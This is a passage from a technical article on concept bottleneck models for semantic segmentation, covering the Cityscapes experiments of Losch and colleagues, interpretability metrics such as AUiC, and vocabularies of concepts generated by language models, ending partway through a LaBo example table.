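The loss in the first phase uses softmax probabilities, which add up to 1 across the parts. When Losch and colleagues passed these probabilities to the later layers instead of the raw scores, with the bottleneck after the pyramid pooling, the mIoU fell from 74.7% to 43.0%. One likely reason is that a patch of sidewalk shows none of the listed parts, yet its probabilities must still add up to 1, whereas its raw scores can all be low. Raw scores can also preserve small differences, such as between two very low scores for "eyebrow", that have little to do with eyebrows but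 may help to separate sidewalk from road. The drop suggests that the later layers depend heavily on information that a list of the most probable concepts would leave out.

### Accuracy by position

The bottleneck can go almost anywhere in the network. Losch and colleagues tried six positions in PSPNet in 2019, always with the same 70 concepts. In 2021 they trained PSPNet again with a different procedure and added MS-OCRNet, a stronger network from 2020. The results are mIoU percentages on the Cityscapes validation images:

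| Position of the bottleneck | Features replaced by 70 scores | PSPNet, 2019 | PSPNet, 2021 | MS-OCRNet, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | | 78.5 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| No bottleneck, 10,000 more training steps | | 76.2 | | |
| After block 1 | 128 | 74.4 | | |
| After block 2 | 256 | 74.7 | | |
| After block 3 | 512 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| After block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| After block 5 | 2,048 | | | 77.3 |
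| After pyramid pooling | 4,096 | 72.8 | 74.7 | |
| Before the last layer | 512 | 65.1 | | |

The 2019 results depend on which network without a bottleneck is used for comparison. With a bottleneck after block 4, mIoU was 2.3 points lower than the original PSPNet's, but no lower than that of a PSPNet trained for 10,000 more steps. Losch and colleagues ran the second network as a control because several bottleneck networks labelled slightly more pixels correctly than the original PSPNet, yet had a lower mIoU. They attribute this to the training loss, which counts pixels and not classes, so further training favours large classes such as road over small ones. The extra training changed PSPNet in the same way, raising its pixel accuracy from 95.2% to 95.6% and lowering its mIoU from 78.5% to 76.2%.

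The control supports their claim that the concepts themselves lower the score only slightly after block 4. But anyone choosing a network for a car could still use the original, which scores 78.5%, so adding the bottleneck this way does lose 2.3 points. The 2021 experiment is a better comparison, because Losch and colleagues trained the reference networks themselves. In that experiment, the bottleneck lowered the score by 0.2 points for PSPNet after block 4 and by 1.8 for MS-OCRNet. The change of procedure alone raised the score after block 3 from 73.1% to 76.4%, a gain larger than the loss from the bottleneck at most positions in 2021, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

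The positions also differ in how much a person can learn from them. When the bottleneck is after block 4, many non-linear layers follow it and can combine the 70 scores across wide areas of the image. This flexibility lets the network recover its accuracy, but nobody can read from a table of weights how "wheel" and "metal" led to "car". When the bottleneck is after the pyramid pooling, the rest of the network combines scores only within a square of 3 × 3 neighbouring locations, which makes single decisions much easier to examine. When it is just before the last layer, the 70 scores go directly into the final classification. This arrangement is the closest to a bird classifier with a linear label predictor, but it loses by far the most accuracy, scoring 13.4 points below the original and 11.1 below the control.

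The 74.4% accuracy with the bottleneck after block 1 is suspicious, because features so early in a network mostly describe edges, colours and simple textures. A linear map can hardly find an eyebrow or a bicycle saddle in them. The bottleneck there only reduces 128 features to 70, so most of the information probably survives regardless of what the channels measure. A network can therefore be accurate even if its bottleneck channels do not detect their concepts.

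All these figures come from the networks of their time. When the 2021 paper appeared, the best published result for MS-OCRNet was already 85.1%, achieved with more training data than Losch and colleagues used. They left out the extra data to keep the two networks comparable, so their results do not show whether a bottleneck would lower the score more in a network that accurate.

### Accuracy by vocabulary size

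Losch and colleagues also varied the number of concepts while keeping the bottleneck after the pyramid pooling. They chose each smaller vocabulary by hand, keeping the concepts they considered most important for streets:

| Parts | Materials | All concepts | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 351 | 26 | 377 | 95.7% | 76.4% |
| 144 | 18 | 162 | 95.7% | 76.0% |
| 59 | 11 | 70 | 94.3% | 72.8% |
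| 30 | 6 | 36 | 93.3% | 65.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 82.1% | 26.0% |

They conclude that performance is "fairly robust" to the number of concepts. That fairly describes pixel accuracy down to 36 concepts, but mIoU fell by more than 11 points over the same reduction. With six concepts, mIoU collapsed, although the network still labelled 82% of the pixels correctly.

The results at the top of the table are more puzzling, because Cityscapes has no class for furniture, household appliances or animals. Removing the furniture and appliance concepts, which cut the set from 377 concepts to 162, lowered the mIoU by 0.4 points. Removing the concepts related to animals, which cut it to 70, lowered the mIoU by another 3.2 points.

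Some of this may come from real resemblance, since a table leg looks a little like a pole and a cabinet door a little like the door of a house. However, a detector can be useful without finding its concept. Each one computes a weighted sum of the same 4,096 features at every location, whether or not its concept is present. If the "ear of a cat" score happens to be slightly lower on sidewalks than on roads, the later layers can use the difference to label sidewalks better, and the explanation then includes a cat's ear even if the scene has no cat.

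Another experiment supports this second reading. Losch and colleagues compared vocabularies of relevant concepts with equally large vocabularies of irrelevant ones, at five sizes from 6 to 86 concepts. The relevant concepts gave clearly higher pixel accuracy in small vocabularies, especially those below about 60 concepts, but the difference was negligible at 86. They suspect that 86 concepts are more than the task needs.

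Geometry may help explain the result. Any three measurements along sufficiently different directions fix the position of a point in a room, whatever the directions are called. Similarly, if the features that separate the 19 classes vary mainly along a few dozen directions, 86 different weighted sums will preserve most of that information. The names matter when there are few channels, because each channel then has to measure something useful, but with many channels the network can recover the information it uses to separate the classes from almost any set.

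The experiment has two weaknesses. First, it measures pixel accuracy, which small classes barely affect, so relevant concepts might still help with motorcycles or traffic signs even with 86 concepts. Second, the definition of "relevant" changed. Losch and colleagues write that Broden+ held no further concepts they deemed necessary beyond their 70, yet for this comparison they counted 86 as relevant and drew the irrelevant ones from the remaining 291. They mention that mirrors, columns, stairways and doors could have been added as whole objects, but most of these already appear as parts or come from very different scenes, such as mirrors in indoor photographs.

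Accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop adding concepts, because it would favour 162 concepts over 70 even though the extra channels would mostly refer to animals that are not in the picture. Losch and colleagues accepted lower accuracy and chose the smaller list because they wanted few channels with little overlap in meaning.

### Later concept-based segmentation models

By 2021, Losch and colleagues saw their method as limited by its need for concept labels and by uncertainty about which concepts to choose. They also built a bottleneck without concept labels. Its channels form one or more groups, and only one channel per group can be active at each location. After the pyramid pooling in PSPNet, such a bottleneck reached 77.5% with 40 channels in use, compared with 74.7% for the 70 named concepts. After block 4, it did worse than the named concepts, reaching 75.5% at best.

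Many of its channels matched whole Cityscapes classes. In one network, separate channels responded to road, buildings, persons and riders. Training without concept labels therefore produced much the same concepts that Losch and colleagues had ruled out in 2019.

Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation*, used examples instead of named concepts. They compared regions of a new image with patches from training images, called prototypes, at several scales. The resulting explanation can show that part of a car resembles a particular headlight in a training photograph. This method needs no part labels, but the viewer has to work out what the two patches have in common, which could be the shape, the colour or the reflection.

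Porta and colleagues report that their method narrows the gap to ordinary networks on data that includes Cityscapes. On the object dataset Pascal VOC, the gap remained substantial, according to figures collected in *PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026). The ordinary network reached 77.69%, an earlier prototype model called ProtoSeg 71.98%, and Porta and colleagues' model 71.80%.

Adamczyk and colleagues avoid this loss by leaving the finished network's predictions unchanged. Just before the last layer, they rotate the feature vector x with an orthogonal matrix M, and they rotate the weights W of the last layer to match. The rotations cancel:

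(WM)(Mᵀx) = Wx

The class scores therefore stay exactly the same for every M. Training searches for a rotation in which each strongly active channel responds to one compact region of the image, and the explanation then shows training patches that activate the same channel. The network's accuracy on Pascal VOC stayed at 85.70%, but the equation guarantees this, so it is not evidence for or against the explanations. The rotation also keeps the same number of channels, so unlike the 70 concepts, it does not give a person a short list to check.

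*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) returns to named concepts. It trains a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 dictionary entries on CLIP vectors for small image patches, allowing about 12 active entries per patch, and automatically matches each entry to a name from a large list of words. The model needs no pixel labels. It rebuilds each patch vector from its active concepts and picks the class whose name has the most similar text vector.

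The explanation follows from the arithmetic. If aₖ is the activation of concept k, dₖ its dictionary vector and b a constant vector, the rebuilt patch is v = b + Σₖ aₖdₖ. For a class name with the text vector t, scaled to length 1, the similarity is

(b · t + Σₖ aₖ(dₖ · t)) / ‖v‖

The length ‖v‖ is the same for every class at a given patch, so the sum determines the predicted class, and each concept contributes aₖ(dₖ · t) to that sum. These contributions can be listed in a readable table, much as they can for a linear label predictor. The 2019 network had such a predictor only when the bottleneck came just before the last layer.

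On Cityscapes, the concept-based model by Wittenmayer and colleagues reached an mIoU of 38.5%, compared with 39.4% for CLIP-DINOiser, a similar model without concepts. Over eight benchmarks, the averages were 41.3% and 41.4%. Using concepts therefore lowered mIoU very little. The Cityscapes result is only about half that of PSPNet, but PSPNet was trained on thousands of labelled street scenes, while the concept-based model received only the class names.

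The size of the vocabulary hardly mattered either. Dictionaries of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 entries averaged 41.1%, 41.3% and 40.8%. All three are far larger than the vocabularies of 2019 and too large for a person to review in full, but a single patch has only about a dozen active concepts to read.

An automatically built vocabulary can include class-level concepts. Wittenmayer and colleagues show a dictionary entry named "motor car", for example. If that entry dominates the explanation for a car, the reader learns as little as from the "car" channel that the 2019 vocabulary left out. The researchers partly address this by linking general concepts to more specific ones, including parts, based on which concepts are active in the same patches. A reader can then look under "motor car" to see which more specific concepts were also active.

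The method in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raised mIoU for the outlines of whole classes on ImageNet photographs from 57.1% to 60.2%, and for those of concepts by about 1.5 points from 46.2%. But the paper cautions that good object segmentation is not enough for a reliable concept bottleneck model.

Whether "car" is a useful concept also depends on what is being explained. *C-DFF* (2026) uses the 19 Cityscapes classes as concepts for diagnosing driving-perception systems. It overlays a map of the evidence behind a system's output on a map of the classes, both reduced to a 16 × 16 grid. Learning that the evidence lay on a car and not on the road beside it is informative here, because the class map is not the output being explained.

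## Whether parts and materials explain the segmentation

A network with 70 part and material channels can segment streets well without using "window" or "brick" to recognise a building. To test whether the network uses such concepts, Losch and colleagues removed the evidence for one class at a time. For buildings, they set every positive score of a building concept to 0, reran the later layers on the 500 validation images, and measured the IoU of each class. If the later layers rely on these concepts to recognise buildings, this should remove buildings from the output without removing cars.

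They tested four groups of concepts with the bottleneck in two positions. All figures are IoU percentages:

| Bottleneck | Concepts removed | Building | Wall | Car | Truck | Motorcycle | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | None | 91.4 | 51.4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| After block 4 | Building | 0.0 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 70.4 |
| After block 4 | Car | 90.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
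| After block 4 | Motorcycle | 91.2 | 47.6 | 93.5 | 80.1 | 8.9 | 72.0 |
| After block 4 | Bicycle | 91.1 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| After pyramid pooling | Building | 25.5 | 36.8 | 92.5 | 70.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 |
| After pyramid pooling | Car | 90.3 | 48.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 | 56.4 | 73.5 |
| After pyramid pooling | Motorcycle | 90.8 | 50.3 | 93.2 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 73.0 |
| After pyramid pooling | Bicycle | 90.9 | 49.2 | 93.1 | 71.2 | 32.8 | 39.1 |

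Without positive building scores, the network with the bottleneck after block 4 can't find buildings, but it still finds cars almost as well as before. The network with the bottleneck after the pyramid pooling still has an IoU of 25.5% for buildings, so it must recognise some of them from other channels or from negative building scores, which the test left in place.

Removing the car concepts also destroys truck, which falls from 81.1% to 5.6% after block 4. Losch and colleagues explain side effects of this kind by concepts that related classes have in common, such as the wheels and handlebars of bicycles and motorcycles. But the vocabulary has separate channels for the wheel and windshield of a truck, and removing the car concepts leaves those untouched. Either the network recognises trucks through the car channels, or it now labels many cars as trucks. Cars are far more common than trucks,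 so even a small share of mislabelled cars would ruin the IoU for truck. The same may have happened to wall, since in the one image that Losch and colleagues show, the block 4 network relabels the buildings as wall. (The pyramid network relabels them as sky.)

### A second removal test

A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a concept is absent, because the scores have no fixed scale and a channel may typically give −5 where its concept is missing. In the doctoral thesis *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations*, Losch (2024) therefore repeated the test with the 5th percentile of each channel's values in the training set instead of zero. Losch also counts some materials as evidence for a class, such as brick and glass for buildings.

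The results are fractions of the original score, so 1 means no change:

| Concepts removed | Own class, after block 4 | Own class, after pyramid pooling | Other classes hit hardest, after pyramid pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0.00 | 0.00 | Sky 0.14, sidewalk 0.24 |
| Car | 0.00 | 0.00 | Terrain 0.30, truck 0.44 |
| Person | 0.00 | 0.00 | Rider 0.00, sidewalk 0.36 |
| Sky (cloud) | 0.00 | 0.00 | Wall 0.07, fence 0.25 |
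| Vegetation (foliage) | 0.99 | 0.92 | Terrain 0.09, wall 0.52 |
| Road (crosswalk, stone) | 0.20 | 0.98 | Terrain 0.65, fence 0.71 |
| Truck | 0.93 | 0.76 | Wall 0.54, terrain 0.73 |

Small differences from 1 may not be meaningful. The fraction for rider never exceeds 0.84, even when the removed concept is foliage, so these fractions may not have the baseline that the thesis describes.

This test reverses the ranking of the two positions. After the pyramid pooling, building now disappears completely, and Losch describes the relation between concepts and classes as nearly one-to-one. After block 4, removing the building concepts also eliminates bus and train and leaves traffic light at 0.03. One likely reason is that the new test changes the building scores everywhere, including on buses, where the scores may have been slightly negative and the later layers may have learned to use their exact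 values. The test may also produce combinations of scores that did not occur in training, in which case some of the damage comes from those unfamiliar combinations.

Even in the pyramid network, classes and concepts match less closely than "nearly one-to-one" suggests. Terrain depends heavily on the foliage channel, but vegetation barely needs it. Sky needs the "cloud" channel even though a clear sky has no clouds, so that channel probably detects sky in general. Trucks lose less when Losch removes the truck concepts than when he removes the car concepts or the train concepts (0.31), so it would be wrong to explain this network's truck predictions by truck wheels. The thesis concludes that six classes (person, car, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle) depend strongly on their own concepts, and its error analysis concentrates on them.

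Even for those six, the test covers only the step from scores to classes. Removing the "window of a car" channel would harm the segmentation just as much if the channel responded to whole cars.

### What the wrong predictions have in common

To study mistakes, Losch and colleagues used the network with the bottleneck after the pyramid pooling, where each decision depends on only 3 × 3 neighbouring locations. They averaged the scores over these nine locations, which turned each prediction into a list of 70 numbers. They then grouped similar lists by agglomerative clustering, which starts with each prediction in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. This produced clusters of at most 150 predictions, in which about 90% or more had the same outcome, such as a person the network had missed. For each cluster of errors, they found the nearest cluster of correct predictions.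 The difference between the two shows which scores would have had to change to correct the error.

Losch and colleagues found three patterns. In one, the concept channels misread the image. The network labelled construction beacons, which count as traffic signs, as people, and rated that class over 90 percentage points more probable than the next. The score for "skin" was more than four standard deviations above its average, and the score for "foot" was also high. They suspect the beacons' colour caused the error. Losch adds that Broden+ has no concepts for traffic signs, so no channel could have supported the correct class. In another case, a person's shadow on the road produced a high score for "foot", and the network labelled the shadow as a person.

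Other errors come from conflicting evidence. In one case, a person stood between parked cars. The person concepts scored high there, but the car concepts' scores spread in from both sides and were even higher, so the network labeled the person as a car with high confidence.

The third pattern is missing evidence, mostly in dark or blurry regions. One person was clearly visible in a doorway, but the scores for "leg", "torso" and "foot" were all low, and the network predicted "building". The earlier layers had probably lost the information before it reached the bottleneck.

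These diagnoses are useful because the errors need different repairs. Fixing the error on the beacons would take new concepts or better training images for "skin", while fixing the one on the person between the cars would take later layers that weight the evidence differently. However, "skin" was one of several high scores on the beacons, and a high score alone doesn't prove that it caused the error. Lowering the "skin" score and rerunning the later layers would test whether it did.

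It's also hard to say how common each of the three patterns is, because Losch and colleagues picked their examples by hand and give no totals. For cars, 169,116 wrong predictions formed 2,833 clusters of more than two, and the average cluster came from only 1.4 images, so most clusters are patches of a single object in a single photograph. The beacon cluster, one of the more general ones, had 41 predictions from three images.

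### Confidence from concept scores

A driving system could also use the concept scores to detect unreliable predictions. Losch and colleagues trained one small classifier per class to predict from the scores whether that class was present. When the segmentation network predicted "car", for example, they used the car classifier's output as the confidence in that prediction. The network was 99% accurate on the 76.3% of validation pixels with the highest confidence, compared with about 95% on all validation pixels.

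Classes with matching concepts got better rankings than classes without any, which suggests that the vocabulary matters. But the usual confidence measure, the gap between the two highest class probabilities, did slightly better and needs no concepts. The best of the small classifiers also had a hidden layer of 350 units, so a person can't read off why it rated a pixel as reliable. The test shows that the 70 scores contain enough information to predict many errors, but not that their names are right.

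### Measuring the match between a channel and a concept

Losch and colleagues checked the names by comparing each channel's map with regions that people had outlined. Their measure is the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC), which they compute in four steps.

1. Choose a threshold θ and mark every pixel where the channel's score exceeds it. Call the marked region M and the outlined region of a concept L.
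2. Compute the IoU of M and L, then the IoU of everything outside M and everything outside L, and average the two. This is a balanced mIoU, with two "classes", concept and not concept. Find the threshold that makes it as high as possible.
3. Repeat this for every concept in the dataset and keep the concept with the highest value. Call that value m.
4. Plot the fraction of channels whose m reaches a required level ξ, for all ξ from 0.5 to 1, and double the area under the curve.

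For K channels, the last step is

AUiC = (2/K) ∫ (number of channels with m ≥ ξ) dξ, with ξ running from 0.5 to 1.

Suppose a dataset has 1,100 pixels. A wheel covers 150 of them, and a channel marks 150, including 100 of the wheel's pixels. The IoU for the wheel is 100/200 = 0.5. For the background, 900 pixels lie outside both regions and 1,000 lie outside at least one, so the IoU is 0.9. The balanced mIoU is the average of the two, 0.7. The channel therefore meets every requirement from 0.5 up to 0.7, which gives an area of 0.2. Doubling that area gives the channel's contribution, 0.4. In general, a channel with a balanced mIoU of m contributes 2m − 1, or nothing if m is below 0.5. AUiC is the average contribution, so it is 0 if no channel matches anything and 1 if all match perfectly.

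The curve starts at 0.5 because a channel that marks nothing scores almost 0.5 on a rare concept, the average of 0 for the concept and nearly 1 for the rest. The contribution 2m − 1 is therefore close to the plain IoU for a rare concept.

Balancing the IoU helps with small concepts, because a few stray pixels greatly lower their plain IoU. When Losch and colleagues used plain IoU on Broden, the channel for hair best matched "torso" and "painted". With the balanced version, it best matched "person" (0.57) and "hair" (0.55). The channel for wood matched "wood" best, but at 0.53, so it contributes only 0.06.

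The hair example also shows a weakness of AUiC, which counts a channel's best match even if that match differs from the channel's name. The hair channel scores 0.14 for resembling "person", and on labelled street images the channel for "arm" matched "torso" best, although arms were labelled separately. A high AUiC means that people could find a suitable name for each channel, but that name may differ from the one in the explanation.

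Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 measures of how well a concept describes a channel, though not balanced mIoU. They randomly deleted half of the correct concept's labels, or added as many false ones, and checked whether the score dropped. IoU dropped for at least 93% of the channels in both tests. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative cases, dropped only 54% of the time when false labels were added. Balanced mIoU should pass both tests, because either change would lower it from 1 to about 0.75 for a perfect match with a rare concept.

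AUiC is still biased somewhat upward, because the threshold and the concept are both chosen on the same images used to compute the score. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend choosing a description on one set of data and evaluating it on another.

### Network Dissection's fixed thresholds

AUiC builds on the scoring rule of Network Dissection. Bau and colleagues set each unit's threshold so that only 0.5% of its values, over all images and locations, exceed it. They enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image, compute its plain IoU with every concept in Broden, and call the unit a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

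An IoU threshold of 0.04 is so low that two 100-pixel regions pass if they share only 8 pixels. A layer could therefore get a perfect score even if its channels mostly miss their concepts. Losch and colleagues call this a false sense of security.

The fixed 0.5% causes the opposite problem for large concepts. If road covers a third of all pixels, even a perfect road detector can mark only 0.5% of them, so its IoU can't exceed 0.015 and it fails the test. The rule is also unsuitable for channels whose values are only 0 or 1. On one such layer, Network Dissection identified 4 of 25 channels with its standard settings, while the AUiC procedure identified 20. Oikarinen and colleagues found that one cut-off rarely suits all units, which also favours separate thresholds.

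Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to rank networks, and they report that the ranking stayed the same with other IoU thresholds. When they randomly rotated the features of a layer with 256 units, 80% fewer concepts had a detector by their rule, even though the rotated features contain the same information. So you can't tell from a network's accuracy whether its individual channels match anything a person could name.

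### Named channels and one-hot channels

Broden contains few street scenes, so Losch and colleagues also tested the channels on Cityscapes-Parts, their set of 100 labelled Cityscapes images. Of its 40 concepts, 37 appear in more than 10 images. The supervised channels, named from Broden+, beat the channels of ordinary networks on Cityscapes-Parts, the Cityscapes classes and Broden at every position tested. In the workshop version, which used only 11 roughly labelled images and 38 concepts, AUiC on the parts rose from under 0.1 to over 0.3.

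On the 729 Broden concepts tested, AUiC rose from under 0.05 to about 0.2 late in the network. An AUiC of 0.2 corresponds to an average balanced mIoU of only about 0.6. At that score, the marked and outlined regions for small concepts share about a fifth of their combined area, even at the best possible threshold. Broden should also be an easy test for these channels, because it is close to the data on which they learned their concepts.

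The bottleneck without concept labels scored much higher, though on different concepts. Its channels pass through a softmax that first divides every score by a temperature T. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% when T is 1, but the first probability exceeds 99.99% when T is 0.1. During training, Losch and colleagues quickly lowered T from 1 to 0.01. When using the trained model, they set the highest channel in each group to 1 and the others to 0, a format known as one-hot.

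To check that the later layers work with one channel at a time, they replaced the softmax with strict zeros and ones. With two groups of 10 channels after block 4, this lowered the segmentation mIoU only from 75.1% to 75.0%. In a network trained with a constant temperature and a penalty on uncertain probabilities, the same replacement lowered mIoU from 75.7% to 32.9%, so that network had been storing information in the smaller values.

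Against the 19 Cityscapes classes, the one-hot channels reached an AUiC of about 0.6, compared with 0.05 to 0.1 for ordinary layers. Losch and colleagues conclude that this is a much more effective way to make a network inspectable than forcing chosen concepts onto it, but that depends on what the inspection is for. A network that must distinguish 19 classes, and can pass on only one of a few dozen symbols at each location, will naturally use most of the symbols for classes. The network's final output would also score very well against the classes, but it doesn't explain how the network reached it. A "wheel" channel, even a weakly aligned one, gives a reason that a person can check.

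Class channels show where in a network two classes become distinct. MS-OCRNet had separate channels for persons and riders after block 5, so it distinguished the two before its final layers. This could help an engineer find where a confusion begins.

One-hot channels are also easier to read, because they don't need a well-chosen threshold. To measure this, Losch and colleagues kept each channel's best concept, integrated the balanced mIoU over all thresholds, and recomputed AUiC with the result in place of m. Stability is the new AUiC divided by the original. If a channel's balanced mIoU is 0.7 at its best threshold but only 0.52 over all thresholds, its contribution falls from 0.4 to 0.04, a stability of 0.1. The one-hot channels scored about 0.94, which was almost guaranteed because every threshold between 0 and 1 marks the same pixels. The named channels scored between 0.05 and 0.10, hardly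 better than ordinary layers. They respond to several things at lower strengths, so a person looking at a graded "wheel" map can't tell without labels where the wheels end and the other responses begin.

### Information in the size of a score

Using a softmax made the named channels easier to read in one respect, doubling stability to 0.20. But it also lowered AUiC to 0.07 and cut the segmentation mIoU from 74.7% to 43.0%.

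The softmax removes the overall level of the scores. Suppose "headlight", "mirror" and "bumper" score 5, 2 and 1 on the front of a car, and −1, −4 and −5 on bare asphalt. The differences are the same, so the softmax gives "headlight" 94% in both places. Using the raw scores to distinguish a visible headlight from a patch with none of the listed parts is a legitimate use of the concepts, but using small differences between the scores of absent concepts is a form of leakage.

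Even if the softmax left only one part and one material at each location, the 59 parts and 11 materials would allow 649 combinations, so a lack of possible combinations can't explain the drop. The one-hot bottleneck reached 77.5% in the same position with 40 channels in use, one active at a time. Its channels were free to learn whatever divisions suited the task, while the named channels had to keep what they had learned from Broden+. Knowing the most probable part and material at each location is apparently not enough to tell the 19 classes apart.

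The size of the drop is uncertain because Losch and colleagues report only one network with the softmax and one without, and because squeezing the scores between 0 and 1 may also have made training harder.

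## Vocabularies written by language models and how they are trimmed

A language model can describe any class that has a name, including the traffic signs for which Broden+ had no parts. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, which took about five minutes and cost about 20 cents per class. Descriptions of 200 bird species would therefore cost about $40, while the bird dataset CUB required millions of answers from paid workers.

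Methods of this kind usually have four steps:

1. Ask a language model what each class looks like.
2. Delete unsuitable phrases.
3. Use CLIP to score the training images against the remaining phrases.
4. Fit a sparse linear label predictor, one in which most weights are zero, to the concept scores.

### Label-free CBM, filter by filter

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-3 for three things about each class: its most important features, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers. For a scuba diver, the features included "flippers" and "a diving tank". The question about surroundings adds concepts such as "a gas station", which can help to recognise a car but describes its setting rather than the car. For birds, they asked only about features.

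An earlier method took its concepts from ConceptNet, a database of links between everyday words. ConceptNet contains little about names like "groove-billed ani". When Oikarinen and colleagues built their bird classifier with ConceptNet concepts, its accuracy was 2.2%, compared with 74.3% with the GPT-3 vocabulary. On four other datasets, the difference was at most about 1.5 percentage points.

They illustrate their five filters on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. GPT-3 wrote 177 phrases, and 142 survived:

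| Filter | Deletes a phrase if | Deleted | Examples | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | It has more than 30 characters | 3 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Class names | Its similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | 10 | "a cat", "cars", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Duplicates | Its similarity to a phrase already on the list exceeds 0.9 | 10 | "4 wheels", "a gasoline station" | 154 |
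| Presence | Its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | 7 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Learnability | The trained detector's similarity to CLIP's scores is below 0.45 | 5 | "a bed", "a wheel" | 142 |

The length filter keeps explanations readable, but long phrases can be the most precise. One of the three it deleted described feet with two toes pointing forward and two backward, like those of parrots and woodpeckers. A birdwatcher would learn more from that description than from "a large body", which stayed in the vocabulary.

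The class-name filter automates the rule Losch and colleagues used to leave out "car". It compares phrases as vectors from two text encoders, so it also finds synonyms, such as "a plane" for the class airplane. It can still miss a phrase that is only part of a class name. For example, the vocabulary for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, kept "a poodle", which then appeared in an explanation for the class miniature poodle.

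The duplicate filter removed "4 wheels" because "four wheels" was already on the list. It also removed "a large, muscular body" and "a large boxy body" as too similar to "a large body". The first sounds like a description of a horse and the second like one of a truck, so the filter removed the words that distinguish them, "muscular" and "boxy".

The presence filter is meant to remove concepts that the training images don't show, but it removed "legs" and "long legs" from the vocabulary of a dataset full of deer, horses and dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP gives low scores to low-resolution images, and they used higher cut-offs for datasets with larger images (0.26 for birds, 0.28 for ImageNet). The filter therefore depends on what CLIP recognises, and CLIP may miss things that the images show.

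The learnability filter comes after the concept layer has been trained. This layer is a linear map that turns the features of any image network, not just CLIP's, into one score per concept. Let q be one concept's scores over all training images and p the CLIP scores of the same images for its phrase, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises

sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

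where the cube applies to each entry. A score of 3 becomes 27 and a score of 1 stays 1, so the images that match the phrase best dominate the result. The detector for "a wheel" fell below 0.45 on held-out images and had to go. "Four wheels" passed, although any picture that shows four wheels also shows a wheel.

The filters barely affect accuracy, which was 86.3% with all of them and 86.6% with none, but they change the explanations. Without filters, the three largest weights for the class automobile belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". With filters, "four wheels" and "a steering wheel" had the largest weights.

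The label predictor is then trained to minimise the usual label loss plus a penalty, which is almost entirely the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty reduces a weight to exactly zero if it contributes little. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty's strength so that each class kept 25 to 35 concepts, out of about 4,500 on ImageNet. Without the penalty, the ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of a typical decision.

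The vocabulary also depends on chance, because GPT-3 writes a different list each time. For ImageNet, the first run ended with 4,523 concepts and the second with 4,380. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, but the explanation for the same photograph could use different concepts and weights.

To check the names, Oikarinen and colleagues showed online workers the ten highest-scoring images for each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts. The workers agreed that the phrase described the images in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for an ordinary network's units, which another method had named automatically. Four of the researchers rated a sample without knowing which model it came from. They were stricter than the workers but also preferred the concept layer. The test covers only the highest scores, so it doesn't show whether a middling score for "four wheels" has anything to do with wheels.

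### Choosing phrases with LaBo

LaBo, by Yang and colleagues, generates many more phrases and selects a fixed number for each class, 50 by default. It prompts a language model to describe the general look, appearance, colour, pattern and shape of the class. A smaller language model splits the answers into short phrases, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest".

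Some class names are ambiguous. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about "bishop of Llandaff", a dahlia, it wrote about a clergyman until they added the word "flower". They also kept class names out of the vocabulary by replacing "the orange dahlia" with "the flower" and by deleting phrases such as "a cake made of carrot" for the class carrot cake.

For a class with the candidate phrases S, LaBo looks for the set C of k phrases with the highest value of

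F(C) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(s, c).

The first sum runs over the selected phrases c and measures discriminability. To compute D(c), LaBo averages the CLIP scores for phrase c over the training images of each class y and divides by the total over all classes. The result is a share p(y|c) for each class, and

D(c) = Σ p(y|c) log p(y|c), summed over all classes y.

This is the negative of the entropy. It is 0 if one class has the whole share and lowest if all classes have equal shares. D doesn't depend on which class has the largest share, so a phrase written for a horse could score well because it picks out trucks.

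The second sum measures coverage. For every candidate phrase s, it adds the cosine similarity φ(s, c) between s and the closest selected phrase c. A set of near-duplicates has low coverage because most other candidates are dissimilar to all of them.

LaBo builds the set greedily, each time adding the phrase that raises F the most. Yang and colleagues chose this type of function because the greedy set's value of F is within a constant factor of the best possible value.

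Suppose LaBo has to choose two of four phrases for the northern cardinal, and the other classes are the scarlet macaw and the mallard. All the numbers are invented, and α and β are both 1. Two of the phrases describe the crest and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. "Black mask" has a similarity of 0.4 to each of them, and "two wings" has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the other three phrases.

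| Phrase | Shares (cardinal, macaw, mallard) | D | Coverage added, round 1 | Change in F, round 1 | Coverage added, round 2 | Change in F, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed red crest | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.64 | 2.6 | **1.96** | | |
| Red crest on the head | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.80 | 2.6 | 1.80 | 0.1 | −0.70 |
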